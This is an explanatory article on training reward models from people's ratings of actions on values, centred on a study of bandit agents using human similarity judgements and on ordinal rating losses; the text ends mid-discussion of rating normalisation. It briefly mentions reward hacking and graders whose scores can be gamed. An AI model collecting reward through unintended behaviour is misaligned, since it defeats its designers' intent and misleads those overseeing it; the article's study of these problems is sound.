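# Learning Reward Models from Many People's Value Ratings of Actions

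## What is a reward model learned from ratings of actions?

A reward model is a function that gives any action a score. Developers fit it to human judgements of actions and then train an AI system, the agent, to choose actions that score highly. The action may be a deed described in a sentence, a stretch of a robot's movement, or an answer from a language model (a system such as ChatGPT that writes text). Developers can collect these judgements by asking people, called raters, to rate actions on values, which are standards such as fairness, honesty or compassion. A rating is the number or category that one rater gives one action on one value.

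The words "reward" and "value" can confuse newcomers. Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences* that "reward" comes from the study of animal behaviour, where it was a scale of how good an action is. In the same literature, researchers who work on learning algorithms use "value" for a numerical estimate of future reward, while people who write about ethics use it for a moral principle, which is the sense that applies to ratings of actions.

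### Why learn a reward from people?

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's goal as finding the policy π that maximises

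J(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here R(s,a) is the reward for action a in situation s, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the situations and actions that the policy leads to. If the agent acts only once, just the first term remains, and the best policy picks the action with the highest R.

So somebody has to supply R, and in some tasks a programmer can write it down. For a simulated walking robot, Yu and colleagues describe a hand-written reward that combines credit for surviving and moving forward with a penalty for control effort, all of which a simulator can measure. The danger is reward hacking, in which the agent collects high rewards through behaviour the designer never wanted.

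A reward for honesty is harder to write down than a reward for walking. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot assistant that steals candy and receives a penalty from the person it serves. If this happened in a shop, a programmer could add a rule that deducts points whenever the robot leaves with goods it has not paid for. But that rule would punish the robot for accepting a free sample, and it would not cover stealing coins from a neighbour's table. The robot's owner could tell these cases apart immediately, but probably could not state a rule for doing so. The reason for learning rewards from people, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), is that they recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can define it.

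The owner can't follow the robot around all day, though. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) points out that an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that paying a person to judge all of it would cost too much. Its solution was to collect a small number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and let the agent learn from the model's scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach behaviours for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand.

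Training then runs as a loop. The agent acts, people judge a sample of its actions, and an algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores match those judgements. Meanwhile, the agent takes many more actions, the reward model scores each one, and a second algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that scored well.

For language models the usual goal includes a penalty for straying from the original model. Halpern and colleagues give it as

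maximise E[ r(x,y) ] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where r(x,y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and KL measures how far the new policy has drifted from the original one, π_base. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. In the ideal case the trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to π_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)), and a little arithmetic shows what follows. Take two answers that the original model gives equally often, and let the reward model score one of them 0.1 higher. With β = 1 the trained model favours that answer by about 1.1 to 1. With β = 50 it favours it by about 148 to 1. A small error in the reward can therefore become a large error in behaviour, which is why it matters so much how the scores came about.

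### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

Raters can also judge actions without giving numbers. In a pairwise comparison, a person says only which of two actions is better. For example, the robot's owner might say that asking for a sweet is better than taking one.

Training differs for ratings and comparisons. With ratings, the reward model learns to predict the number a person gave. If the owner gave the theft 10 out of 100 and the model predicts 30, the squared error is 20² = 400, and the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce it. Comparisons don't include a target number, so the model learns to predict which action wins, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses squared error for ratings and a prediction loss for comparisons.

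In language-model training, almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that people generally find comparisons easier to give and that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency, but it adds that each comparison conveys little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, whereas a score from 0 to 100 could carry more than six if raters could tell 101 levels apart.

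Rating may be less of a burden than is often assumed. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had participants rate recorded segments of behaviour from simulated control tasks, fitted five reward models to each participant's ratings, and trained a separate agent on each model. Participants generally did not find the rating difficult. However, they were rating movements, so this is little evidence that people would find it easy to rate a theft committed out of compassion.

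A better argument for ratings, at least for values, is that they can measure each value separately. In a typical comparison, people choose only which answer is better. Their choice may depend on the answer's honesty, tone or length, and Lambert observes that a reward model combines all of these into one number. Developers could ask people which of two actions is more honest, but separate ratings for each value directly record when an action is both kind and dishonest.

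### Judging an action and liking it

The owner's child may be delighted when the robot comes home with stolen sweets, and may also know that stealing is wrong. A rating scale can capture either reaction, depending on the question. Wynn and colleagues asked some raters how ethical each action was and others how enjoyable it was, both on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent trained on the ethics ratings would behave differently from one trained on the enjoyment ratings.

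A vaguer question leaves the rater to decide which standard to judge by. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tests whether language models can separate cultural expectations from personal preferences. In one of its cases, a guest in India likes to eat while the food is hot, but custom there often has guests wait for the host to begin the meal. If asked whether waiting or starting is "better", the guest could sincerely give either answer.

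A deeper worry is that the rater may have had no view before being asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that in many domains people form a judgement on the spot, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. If so, careful wording helps determine which judgement they form, but it can't guarantee that the judgement will last.

### The table of ratings

All the ratings can be arranged in a table with three dimensions: people, actions and values. The entry y(p,a,v) is the rating that person p gives action a on value v. If the owner gives the theft 10 for honesty, y(owner, theft, honesty) = 10.

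Most cells are empty. In *Marformer*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same structure but call its dimensions judges, items and criteria, and they note that filling it completely would be prohibitively expensive. Their largest simulated data set has 50 judges, 5,000 items and 9 criteria, or 2.25 million cells. Only four judges rate each item, so at most 180,000 cells, or 8 percent, contain a number. A table for a working household robot would be even emptier, since nobody can list in advance everything the robot might do.

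An agent, however, needs one score for each action. Getting those scores from the table takes three steps, which a few invented ratings can illustrate.

| Rater | Action | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Takes sweets for a crying child | 10 | 80 |
| Owner | Walks past the crying child | 60 | 10 |
| Shopkeeper | Takes sweets for a crying child | 0 | 40 |
| Shopkeeper | Walks past the crying child | 60 | 30 |
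| Nobody yet | Pockets a coin left on the counter | – | – |

The first step is to combine different people's ratings, which is called aggregation. Averaging the owner's and the shopkeeper's ratings gives the theft 5 for honesty and 60 for compassion, and gives walking past 60 and 20. If both values count equally, walking past scores 40 and the theft 32.5. On the owner's ratings alone, the theft scores 45 and walking past 35. Fitting the reward model to one person's judgements is called personalisation, and here it means the robot learns to steal instead of walking past.

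Combining values is the second step, and it can reverse the result just as easily. If we return to the average of both raters and count compassion three times as much as honesty, the theft scores higher, 46.25 to 30. The "three times" is a value weight, and people differ in the weights they would choose. A weighted sum also lets enough compassion make up for any amount of dishonesty, which not everyone will accept. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in checklists for grading language models, where an answer that fails a critical requirement can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One alternative it discusses is to group requirements so that all of them must hold.

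The third step is to estimate scores for actions that nobody rated, such as pocketing the coin. The reward model has to base these scores on how closely the actions resemble rated ones. If it groups actions by the objects involved, it will wrongly give buying sweets a low honesty score because stealing sweets has one. Grouping them by whether the owner of the goods agreed will correctly give pocketing the coin a low score.

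### Which of the steps are ethical choices?

Each step involves a choice, but evidence can settle the third far more completely than the others. A developer can check a guess about the coin by asking the raters about it, but nothing in the table shows the correct way to combine the owner's ratings with the shopkeeper's.

Averaging people's ratings is a good way to estimate a single right answer when raters differ only through noise, such as misreading the action or pressing the wrong key. When raters understand the action and disagree about it, fitting a single reward amounts to a collective decision about whose judgement prevails, as Halpern and colleagues argue. Much work on language data has assumed a single right answer. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the older practice of merging everyone's labels into one "gold label"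 for each text, and the newer practice of keeping each person's view.

Combining values also involves both measurement and ethics. If raters give an overall score as well as separate ones, a researcher can work out how they combine the separate scores. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, did this with reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation before giving an overall rating. Under a simplified model of the process, they estimated that nearly 16 percent of decisions on papers would change if every reviewer combined the three scores in the same way. Researchers can use such data to learn how a person trades one value against another, but a developer still has to decide whose trade-off the robot should adopt.

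A developer can also merge only some of people's judgments. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) proposes using one shared account of how well each action accords with each value, then grouping people by how they rank the values. In the shop example, there would be a single judgment of how dishonest the theft was, but the owner and the shopkeeper could still differ on how much dishonesty matters.

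### Testing a reward model on what it has not seen

Generalisation is accuracy on actions, contexts or people not seen in training. The coin is a new action. Taking sweets from a bowl marked "free" is a familiar action in a new context, and a customer who has never rated anything is a new person. Halpern and colleagues list much the same directions for language models, which must handle new answers, new prompts and a population far larger than the sample of raters.

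Researchers measure generalisation with held-out data, which are judgements kept out of training and used only for testing. Which judgements they hold out determines what the test measures. Lowmanstone and colleagues tested prediction methods on 46 data sets and held out about 5 percent of the ratings in each, but made sure that every text and every rater still appeared at least once in training. This is a fair test of filling gaps among known raters and texts, but not of how the methods would do on a new text or person. To test that, a researcher has to keep every rating of an action, or every rating by a person, out of training. Singh and colleagues did this in one version of their experiment, and used the visible ratings for the test items or judges only when making predictions.

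Accuracy on held-out ratings also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Lambert points out that developers train a reward model to predict judgements but ultimately want a good policy, and a model that predicts judgements better may still produce a worse policy. The robot will seek out the actions that score highest, which may be ones that no rater considered.

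## What happens when people rate fifty actions on ten values?

Wynn and colleagues carried out two of these steps on real ratings. They averaged different people's ratings, then tested whether an agent could choose well among actions it had no ratings for. They did not combine values, because each agent learned only one value at a time. They presented the final version in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

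They hypothesized that an agent would need fewer attempts to learn what people value, and would do less harm while learning, if it grouped actions by similarity the way people do.

### The actions and the ratings

The fifty actions are single sentences adapted from ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the collection for testing whether language models grasp everyday morality. For its section on justice, paid workers wrote reasonable and unreasonable grounds for treating somebody differently or for claiming that somebody deserves something. Wynn and colleagues picked fifty of these examples at random and rewrote each as an action an agent could choose. The actions include "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", "Refuse to pay a taxi after it gives you a ride to work" and "As a lifeguard,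 rescue the distressed girl only because she was flirting with you".

Hendrycks and colleagues had several workers label each scenario and threw out those on which the workers disagreed, because they wanted clear cases and not moral dilemmas. The fifty actions therefore come from material on which an average is unusually likely to represent everyone. They are also alike in form, with 23 of the 50 beginning with "Refuse" or "Demand".

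Wynn and colleagues recruited 200 raters through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and asked each to rate the actions on one value. Each value had twenty raters. The ten values were fairness, honesty, morality, integrity, loyalty, compassion, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on popularity and effect on social status. On the 0-to-100 scale for compassion, for instance, 0 meant a cruel or callous action and 100 meant a very compassionate one.

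Some of the ten values are values only in a loose sense. Raters who score an action's popularity are predicting how other people would react to it, and being difficult doesn't make an action better or worse.

The researchers then averaged the twenty ratings of each action on each value and used only these averages in the experiment. If all 200 people rated all fifty actions, this reduced 10,000 ratings to 500 averages.

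A separate group of 200 people rated how similar the actions were to each other. Each person rated 140 pairs, again from 0 to 100. Fifty actions make 1,225 pairs, so each pair received more than twenty ratings. The researchers averaged these too, producing a table of how similar people find any two of the actions.

### How the agent learned

The setting is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In each run, Wynn and colleagues randomly split the fifty actions into two sets of 25 and used the first for learning.

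On every turn, the program offered the agent ten of the 25 actions. The agent predicted a rating for each and chose one. The program then drew a reward at random from a bell curve centred on the chosen action's average rating, with a standard deviation of 1. If stealing the quarter had an average morality rating of 12, about 95 percent of its rewards would lie between 10 and 14. The agent used the reward to update its predictions. After 1,000 turns, it had to choose among the other 25 actions without any more rewards to learn from.

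An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted rating could settle on a mediocre action and never discover a better one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three actions that either succeed or fail. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. The first has the best record, but five attempts are too few to rule out that the third is better.

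Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, uses randomness to deal with this. For each action, the agent draws a success rate that is plausible given the evidence so far, then takes the action with the highest draw. In the example, it picks the first action with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18, and the second almost never. Wynn and colleagues' agents chose among their ten actions the same way, but drew plausible ratings instead of success rates.

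An agent that learns by trial and error can do harm when its options include theft and cruelty. Safe exploration means learning this way while doing little harm. To measure it, Wynn and colleagues counted how often the agent took a "bad" action, one with an average rating below 50 on the value it was learning. An agent with no notion of similarity has to try all 25 actions to learn their ratings. If the agent can infer from the stolen quarter that refusing to pay the taxi driver is also bad, it can avoid that action without trying it.

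### Predicting a rating from similar actions

The main method for making such inferences was kernel regression. A kernel is a function that returns the similarity between two actions, and here it was a table with fifty rows and fifty columns. The agent had only this table and the rewards it had received so far, and it never read the sentences.

Its prediction for an action x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the actions it has tried:

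f(x) = α₁k(x₁,x) + α₂k(x₂,x) + … + αₙk(xₙ,x)

Here k is the kernel, and the agent chooses the weights α so that the formula reproduces the ratings it has already seen.

Wynn and colleagues work out a case with only two rated actions. Call their ratings y₀ and y₁, measured from the midpoint of 50. Let s be the variance, which is each action's similarity to itself, let d be the similarity of the two rated actions to each other, and let c be the similarity of a new action to each of them. To reproduce the two ratings, the weights must satisfy

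α₀s + α₁d = y₀ and α₀d + α₁s = y₁

Adding the two equations gives (α₀ + α₁)(s + d) = y₀ + y₁. The prediction for the new action is c(α₀ + α₁), so

prediction = c(y₀ + y₁) / (s + d)

Suppose the agent has learned that stealing the quarter rates 20 and refusing to pay the taxi rates 30, so that y₀ = −30 and y₁ = −20. Let s = 1 and d = 0.5. If a new action, say leaving a café without paying, has a similarity of 0.6 to each, the prediction is 0.6 × (−50) / 1.5 = −20, which is a rating of 30. An agent whose table gives the similarity as only 0.3 predicts −10, a rating of 40. (All these numbers are invented.)

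That difference can change what the agent does. If the only alternative has a predicted rating of 35, an agent that picks the action with the highest prediction will pay for its coffee when c is 0.6 and walk out without paying when c is 0.3. Overestimating similarity also causes mistakes. One of the fifty actions is refusing to buy a winter jacket because it has no hood, which is worded like the taxi case but wrongs nobody. If its true similarity to the two bad actions is 0.1, its predicted rating should be about 47. If the table lists the similarity as 0.6, the prediction falls to 30 and the agent avoids a harmless action.

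The d in the formula keeps the agent from counting the same evidence twice. If the two rated actions are nearly identical (d = 0.9), the café prediction rises from 30 to about 34, because the two ratings together give the agent little more information than one would.

### Representational alignment

This method depends entirely on the similarity table, so the experiment mainly tested what happens when the agent's table differs from people's. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) define representational alignment as how closely a model's internal representations match those of humans for the same items. They compare a lack of alignment to the gap between a 16th-century alchemist and a modern chemist, who know the same materials but would struggle to draw the same lesson from an experiment they watched together.

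Researchers can't inspect a person's representations directly, so they compare similarity judgements. Wynn and colleagues ranked the 1,225 pairs of actions from least to most similar, once according to people and once according to a model, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

This measure can miss changes that affect predictions. If a model halved the similarity of every pair, the ranking would stay the same and its alignment would still be perfect, but the café prediction would rise from 30 to 38. This matters less for choosing between actions, because the choice depends only on which prediction is higher.

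More alignment doesn't always help, either. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models with over 425,000 human similarity judgements and found that models with high or low alignment learned new categories from a few examples better than models in the middle. To explain this, they imagine a teacher who answers questions such as "is this closer to A or to B?" A student who would agree with the teacher half the time learns nothing from the answers, but one who would nearly always disagree can reverse every answer. They conclude that alignment is often sufficient for learning from little data but not necessary. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues also warn, in their 2023 survey of the field, *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, that higher alignment does not always improve performance or make behaviour more human-like.

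### Did human-like similarity help?

Wynn and colleagues began with a simulation in which they gave fifty imaginary actions random morality scores from −3 to 3. They defined the similarity of two actions as 6 minus the difference between their scores, then gave agents tables of these similarities with some values replaced by random numbers. Over more than 2,300 runs, agents with less altered tables earned higher rewards and took fewer immoral actions. With kernel regression, the correlation between alignment (how closely an agent's table matched the original) and the number of immoral actions was −0.749. Agents with heavily altered tables did worse than plain Thompson sampling, which ignores similarity.

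The correlation in the simulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the undamaged similarity table is built from the same scores the agent is trying to learn. Two actions with the same score therefore count as identical. When people judge how similar real actions are, they may consider the setting or the people involved as much as right and wrong, so the second part of the experiment is a much harder test.

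For that part, the researchers built similarity tables from twenty models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers that are close together when the sentences have similar meanings. The other four were OpenAI language models, which the researchers asked directly how related two actions were. The models date from 2014 (Doc2Vec) to 2024 (GPT-4o), and newer models have superseded all of them. Their alignment with people was modest. GPT-4 had the highest, at 0.396, and Doc2Vec was among the lowest, at 0.063. Part of the mismatch with people may come from the wording. The researchers asked people how similar two actions were but asked the language models how related they were, and actions such as paying for coffee and stealing coffee are closely related but not very similar.

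The same learning method was then run with each model's table. The correlations below are between how closely a table aligned with people and the average rating of the actions the agent chose.

| Value | While learning (25 actions) | Test on the other 25 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.360 | 0.631 |
| Integrity | 0.230 | 0.610 |
| Loyalty | 0.350 | 0.598 |
| Social status | 0.131 | 0.550 |
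| Compassion | 0.326 | 0.533 |
| Popularity | 0.235 | 0.453 |
| Honesty | 0.075 | 0.405 |
| Fairness | 0.150 | 0.353 |
| Enjoyability | 0.311 | 0.225 |
| Difficulty | 0.130 | −0.241 |

For eight of the ten values, alignment mattered more on new actions than during learning. This makes sense, because in 1,000 turns an agent can try all 25 actions and no longer needs to guess. It can judge new actions only by their similarity to those it has tried.

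A second, more specific result supports the theory. In the two-action formula, a rating carries over to a new action through c, the similarity between the new and rated actions. When Wynn and colleagues measured alignment only on pairs that combined a learning action with a test action, the correlation rose from 0.631 to 0.770 for morality and from 0.353 to 0.573 for fairness. It rose for every other value except difficulty, where it only moved closer to zero, to −0.063.

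The better-aligned models may also have been more capable in general, but that could affect the results only through the tables they supplied, because the language models didn't choose any actions and the same learning method was used with every table. The researchers also shifted each model's similarities step by step towards the human ones, and performance improved for every model. Better alignment didn't always go with better performance, though. In an earlier version of the study, which used only morality ratings, GPT-3.5's table worked well despite an alignment of just 0.147.

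Agents with better-aligned tables nevertheless took slightly more bad actions while learning morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents chose more actions rated just under the cut-off of 50 and far fewer rated near 0. If so, the increase comes from the cut-off, which counts an action rated 49 the same as one rated 2. Averaging how bad the chosen actions were would have measured safe exploration better.

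### A reward for long sentences

To check whether a table of human similarity judgements might help an agent learn anything at all, Wynn and colleagues invented a meaningless reward, the number of characters in an action's description, and a matching table in which two actions are similar if their descriptions have similar lengths. By this measure, "Pick up illegal items at the post office" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party" are almost identical, because their lengths differ by one character.

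During learning, agents did better with the table that matched their reward. When the reward was text length, agents averaged 80.4 with the length table and 70.2 with the human table. When the reward was morality, agents with the human table averaged 80.0 and took about 38 bad actions, while agents with the length table averaged 44.1 and took 594.

On new actions, the human table kept most of its advantage for morality, averaging 71.3 against 51.6. For the length reward, the length table should have won easily, but it averaged 44.3 and the human table 48.3. The researchers traced this to a few runs with unlucky splits of the actions, in which the length table did very badly. With only fifty actions in total, a lot can depend on which 25 end up in the test.

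A later experiment with language models is consistent with the main result. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time. Similarity in the models' internal activity predicted the training's effect on other values with a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for similarity between the values' written descriptions.

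### Language models as agents

Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models play the game. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4, GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Newer models have since replaced them. Each model received a list of the actions tried so far with their rewards, followed by ten numbered options, and had to reply with the number of its choice. The instructions asked for the highest reward and did not mention morality.

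Most of the models averaged less than one immoral action during the whole learning phase, and the worst averaged 2.9, which left little to measure. Wynn and colleagues attributed this to the models' extensive training on human preferences. ETHICS had also been public since 2020, so some of the models may have been trained on the original sentences.

Alignment still had a statistically significant but tiny effect. It had a correlation of 0.1 with average reward (p = 0.013) and −0.16 with immoral actions. With only nine data points, a correlation of 0.1 would be far from significant, so the calculation must have counted many runs of the same models as separate observations. Repeated runs measure those nine models more precisely, but they provide little evidence about whether a tenth would fit the pattern.

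The kernel-regression agents are therefore better evidence than the language models about how similarity helps an agent learn. The language models' results are mainly evidence that fifty clear-cut actions were already too easy a test in 2024.

### Whose values did the agents learn?

The agents learned a group's opinion, because their rewards came from the average ratings of twenty people. The study nevertheless calls this phase "personalization" and describes it as a simulation of an AI system adapting to a user. Averaging also hid the raters' disagreements from the agents. Raters may have differed by 40 points over whether the lifeguard acted well, but the agent received nearly the same number each time it tried that action. Real feedback from twenty people would have been far noisier, and learning from it would probably have taken longer.

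Each rater judged only one value, so the data can't show whether people who are strict about honesty are also strict about loyalty, or how any of them would weigh honesty against compassion. Different groups of twenty people rated fairness and honesty, so a difference between the two sets of averages may come from the values or from the raters. All the morality raters were English speakers in the United States, and Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings cannot represent every perspective.

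Other researchers cannot recover the disagreement either, because the released data contain only the average rating for each action on each value and the average similarity rating for each pair of actions. This protects the participants' privacy, but nobody can use these files to try a different method of aggregation, such as the median, or to find out which actions divided the raters.

This is most frustrating for difficulty, the one value for which alignment didn't help on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends on a person's own abilities, so that an average rating doesn't reflect anything widely shared. They suggest that aligning with a particular individual might work better, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

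The paper's control experiment gives some reason for doubt. An agent that used people's similarity judgements directly averaged 66.2 for difficulty on new actions, against 42.6 for one that used text length, so the averaged judgements did contain useful information about average difficulty. The problem may lie in the language models' tables, which could match people on other aspects of the actions but miss difficulty. Raters may also have understood the question in different ways. For example, demanding a private jet from the neighbours, one of the fifty actions, is easy to do but hard to succeed at.

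Individual differences in similarity judgements could also matter. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared people's similarity ratings with those of AI models, and none of the models accurately reproduced the variation between individuals. To test the explanation for difficulty, researchers would need the same people to rate how difficult the actions are and judge how similar they are. In Wynn and colleagues' study, different people did these two tasks, and nobody judged more than 140 of the 1,225 pairs.

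## What does a number on a rating scale tell a reward model?

Wynn and colleagues used average ratings directly as rewards, so an increase from 20 to 30 counted as much as an increase from 80 to 90. Raters may not intend those increases to be equal. A developer who doubts that they do can train on the class a rater chose instead of the number, or only on the order of the classes.

### Numbers, classes and order

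Suppose the robot's owner rates an action 3 on a five-point scale. Regression trains the model to predict the 3 itself, with squared error as the loss. This treats the five points as evenly spaced, but *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018) points out that they may not be.

In classification, the model gives each of the five classes a probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the class the rater chose. Cross-entropy makes no assumption about the spacing between ratings, but it also ignores their order. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that it does not reflect that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1.

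Ordinal methods keep the order and drop the equal spacing. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe the standard version, in which the model gives an action a score s and also learns thresholds that divide the line of scores into classes. The probability that the rater picks class k or a lower one is

P(class ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − s)

where ζₖ is the threshold above class k and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). With three classes, thresholds at −1 and 1, and a score of 0.5, the model expects "bad" with probability 0.18, "neutral" with 0.44 and "good" with 0.38. If raters rarely say "good", training can move the upper threshold up without moving the lower one. Afsharrad and colleagues applied the method to graded comparisons such as "slightly better", and predicted the grade to within one level about 85 percent of the time on held-out data.

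### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a loss for people who watch short clips of a simulated robot and put each clip in a class. The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over a clip, then rescales the totals so that the worst clip in the data scores 0 and the best scores 1. For a clip with score R, the probability of class i is proportional to

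exp[ −k (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) ]

where Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries of the class, and a larger k means less noise in the ratings. The product is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability. Take three classes with boundaries at 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and let k = 30. A clip that scores 0.5 then has probabilities of 0.11, 0.87 and 0.02. The training loss is cross-entropy, but Wu and colleagues' objection applies only partly, because all the classes lie along one line and a class's probability falls as the score moves away from it.

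The boundaries depend on how often the rater uses each rating. If somebody calls 70 of 100 clips bad, the boundary goes halfway between the 70th and 71st lowest scores. A strict rater and a lenient one therefore get different boundaries if each has a separate reward model.

The method is sensitive to its settings. When one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot, agents learned better with three to seven rating classes than with two or eight. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot using simulated ratings in six classes. The robot's average reward rose from 228 to 478 when they changed k from 0.1 to 1, although results varied widely between runs.

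### R4: training on ranks

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* criticises White and colleagues' loss for pushing every clip towards the middle of its class, even when some "good" clips are better than others. The paper's method, R4, needs no boundaries. At each training step it takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and compares the ranks with the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1² + 0² + 1²)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so R4 smooths the ranking to make it possible to calculate which way to adjust the model.

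Suppose the rater sorts clips without error according to some hidden reward, the reward model is flexible enough to represent that reward, and the ranking step is exact. R4 then guarantees that the reward functions that minimise its loss are exactly those that put every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. With noisy ratings, the loss fits each clip's average rating, so this order is preserved as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

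Training therefore leaves the rater's real reward as one of many that fit the ratings. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 10 for "bad", "neutral" and "good" fit as well as 0, 9 and 10 do. A gamble with even chances of bad and good has an expected reward of 5 under both sets. An agent with the first set would choose that gamble over a certain neutral outcome, which is worth only 1, while an agent with the second would choose the neutral outcome, which is worth 9. The order of the rewards is enough to choose between two actions with known outcomes, but not to decide how much risk is acceptable.

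In the paper's user study, eight people rated clips on scales they chose themselves, with 4 to 12 classes. They could add a new lowest class if they saw a clip worse than they had expected. Agents trained on these ratings did better with R4 than with White and colleagues' loss, averaging 1,410 against 724 in a hopping task. Participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but this figure excludes the first three, who never received the questionnaire. All eight had read instructions on which movements were better. Similar instructions for compassion would tell raters much of what the researchers were trying to learn from them. Each participant had separate reward models, so nobody had to match one person's 4 classes with another's 12.

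### Mixing regression and classification

Wu and colleagues train on both kinds of loss at once. For the regression loss, they turn a rating into a target reward of log(1 + αS), where S is the clip's rating multiplied by its number of steps. For a 50-step clip with α = 0.5, moving from class 1 to class 2 raises the target about three times as much as moving from class 4 to class 5. They chose this curve partly to keep training stable, and did not estimate it from how people use ratings.

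The combined loss is

L = L_class/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L_reg/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂

and the algorithm learns λ₁ and λ₂ along with the reward model. If one part fits badly, its λ grows and it counts for less, while the logarithms stop both from growing without limit. The method beat White and colleagues' on six simulated control tasks. Wu and colleagues argue that people use both kinds of reasoning when they rate, but a program produced all the ratings in these tests by cutting the true reward into bands, so the results cannot support that claim.

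### When raters use the scale differently

All these methods run into trouble when they pool ratings from several people. Suppose three raters score two actions for compassion:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 45 | 55 |
| Rater 3 | 45 | 55 |
| Average | 63.3 | 36.7 |
| Average after stretching each rater to 0–100 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The average favours A, though two of the three raters prefer B. If a developer first stretches each person's ratings to fill the whole scale, the 45s and 55s from raters 2 and 3 become 0s and 100s, and the average favours B.

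Which average is right depends on why raters 2 and 3 stayed near the middle. They may think the actions are almost equally compassionate, or they may see a large difference but dislike extreme numbers. We can write a rating as 50 + b·u, where u is how strongly the person feels and b is how much of the scale they use. A rating of 55 could come from u = 5 and b = 1, or from u = 50 and b = 0.1. More ratings of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, because multiplying every u by ten and dividing b by ten gives the same data. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, describe this as the fundamental problem of identifying scale use, since people differ both in what they feel and in how they report it.

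Differences in level are less harmful than differences in range if everyone rates every action, because a rater who adds 10 to everything raises A and B equally. But in a sparse table like Singh and colleagues', where four judges rate each item, an action can score well just because generous judges rated it.

### Correcting for scale use

The simplest correction is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are. *ELQA* (2022) did this for people who rated answers to questions about English, in case some were more generous than others. Standardising assumes that everyone's real judgements have the same average and the same spread. That assumption fails for a rater who happened to see ten thefts, because the least bad theft will get a score that makes it seem good. When each person rates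 just two actions, standardising has the same effect as stretching, and B wins.

Normalising each person's ratings requires enough of them to estimate that person's average and spread. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes the programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful."

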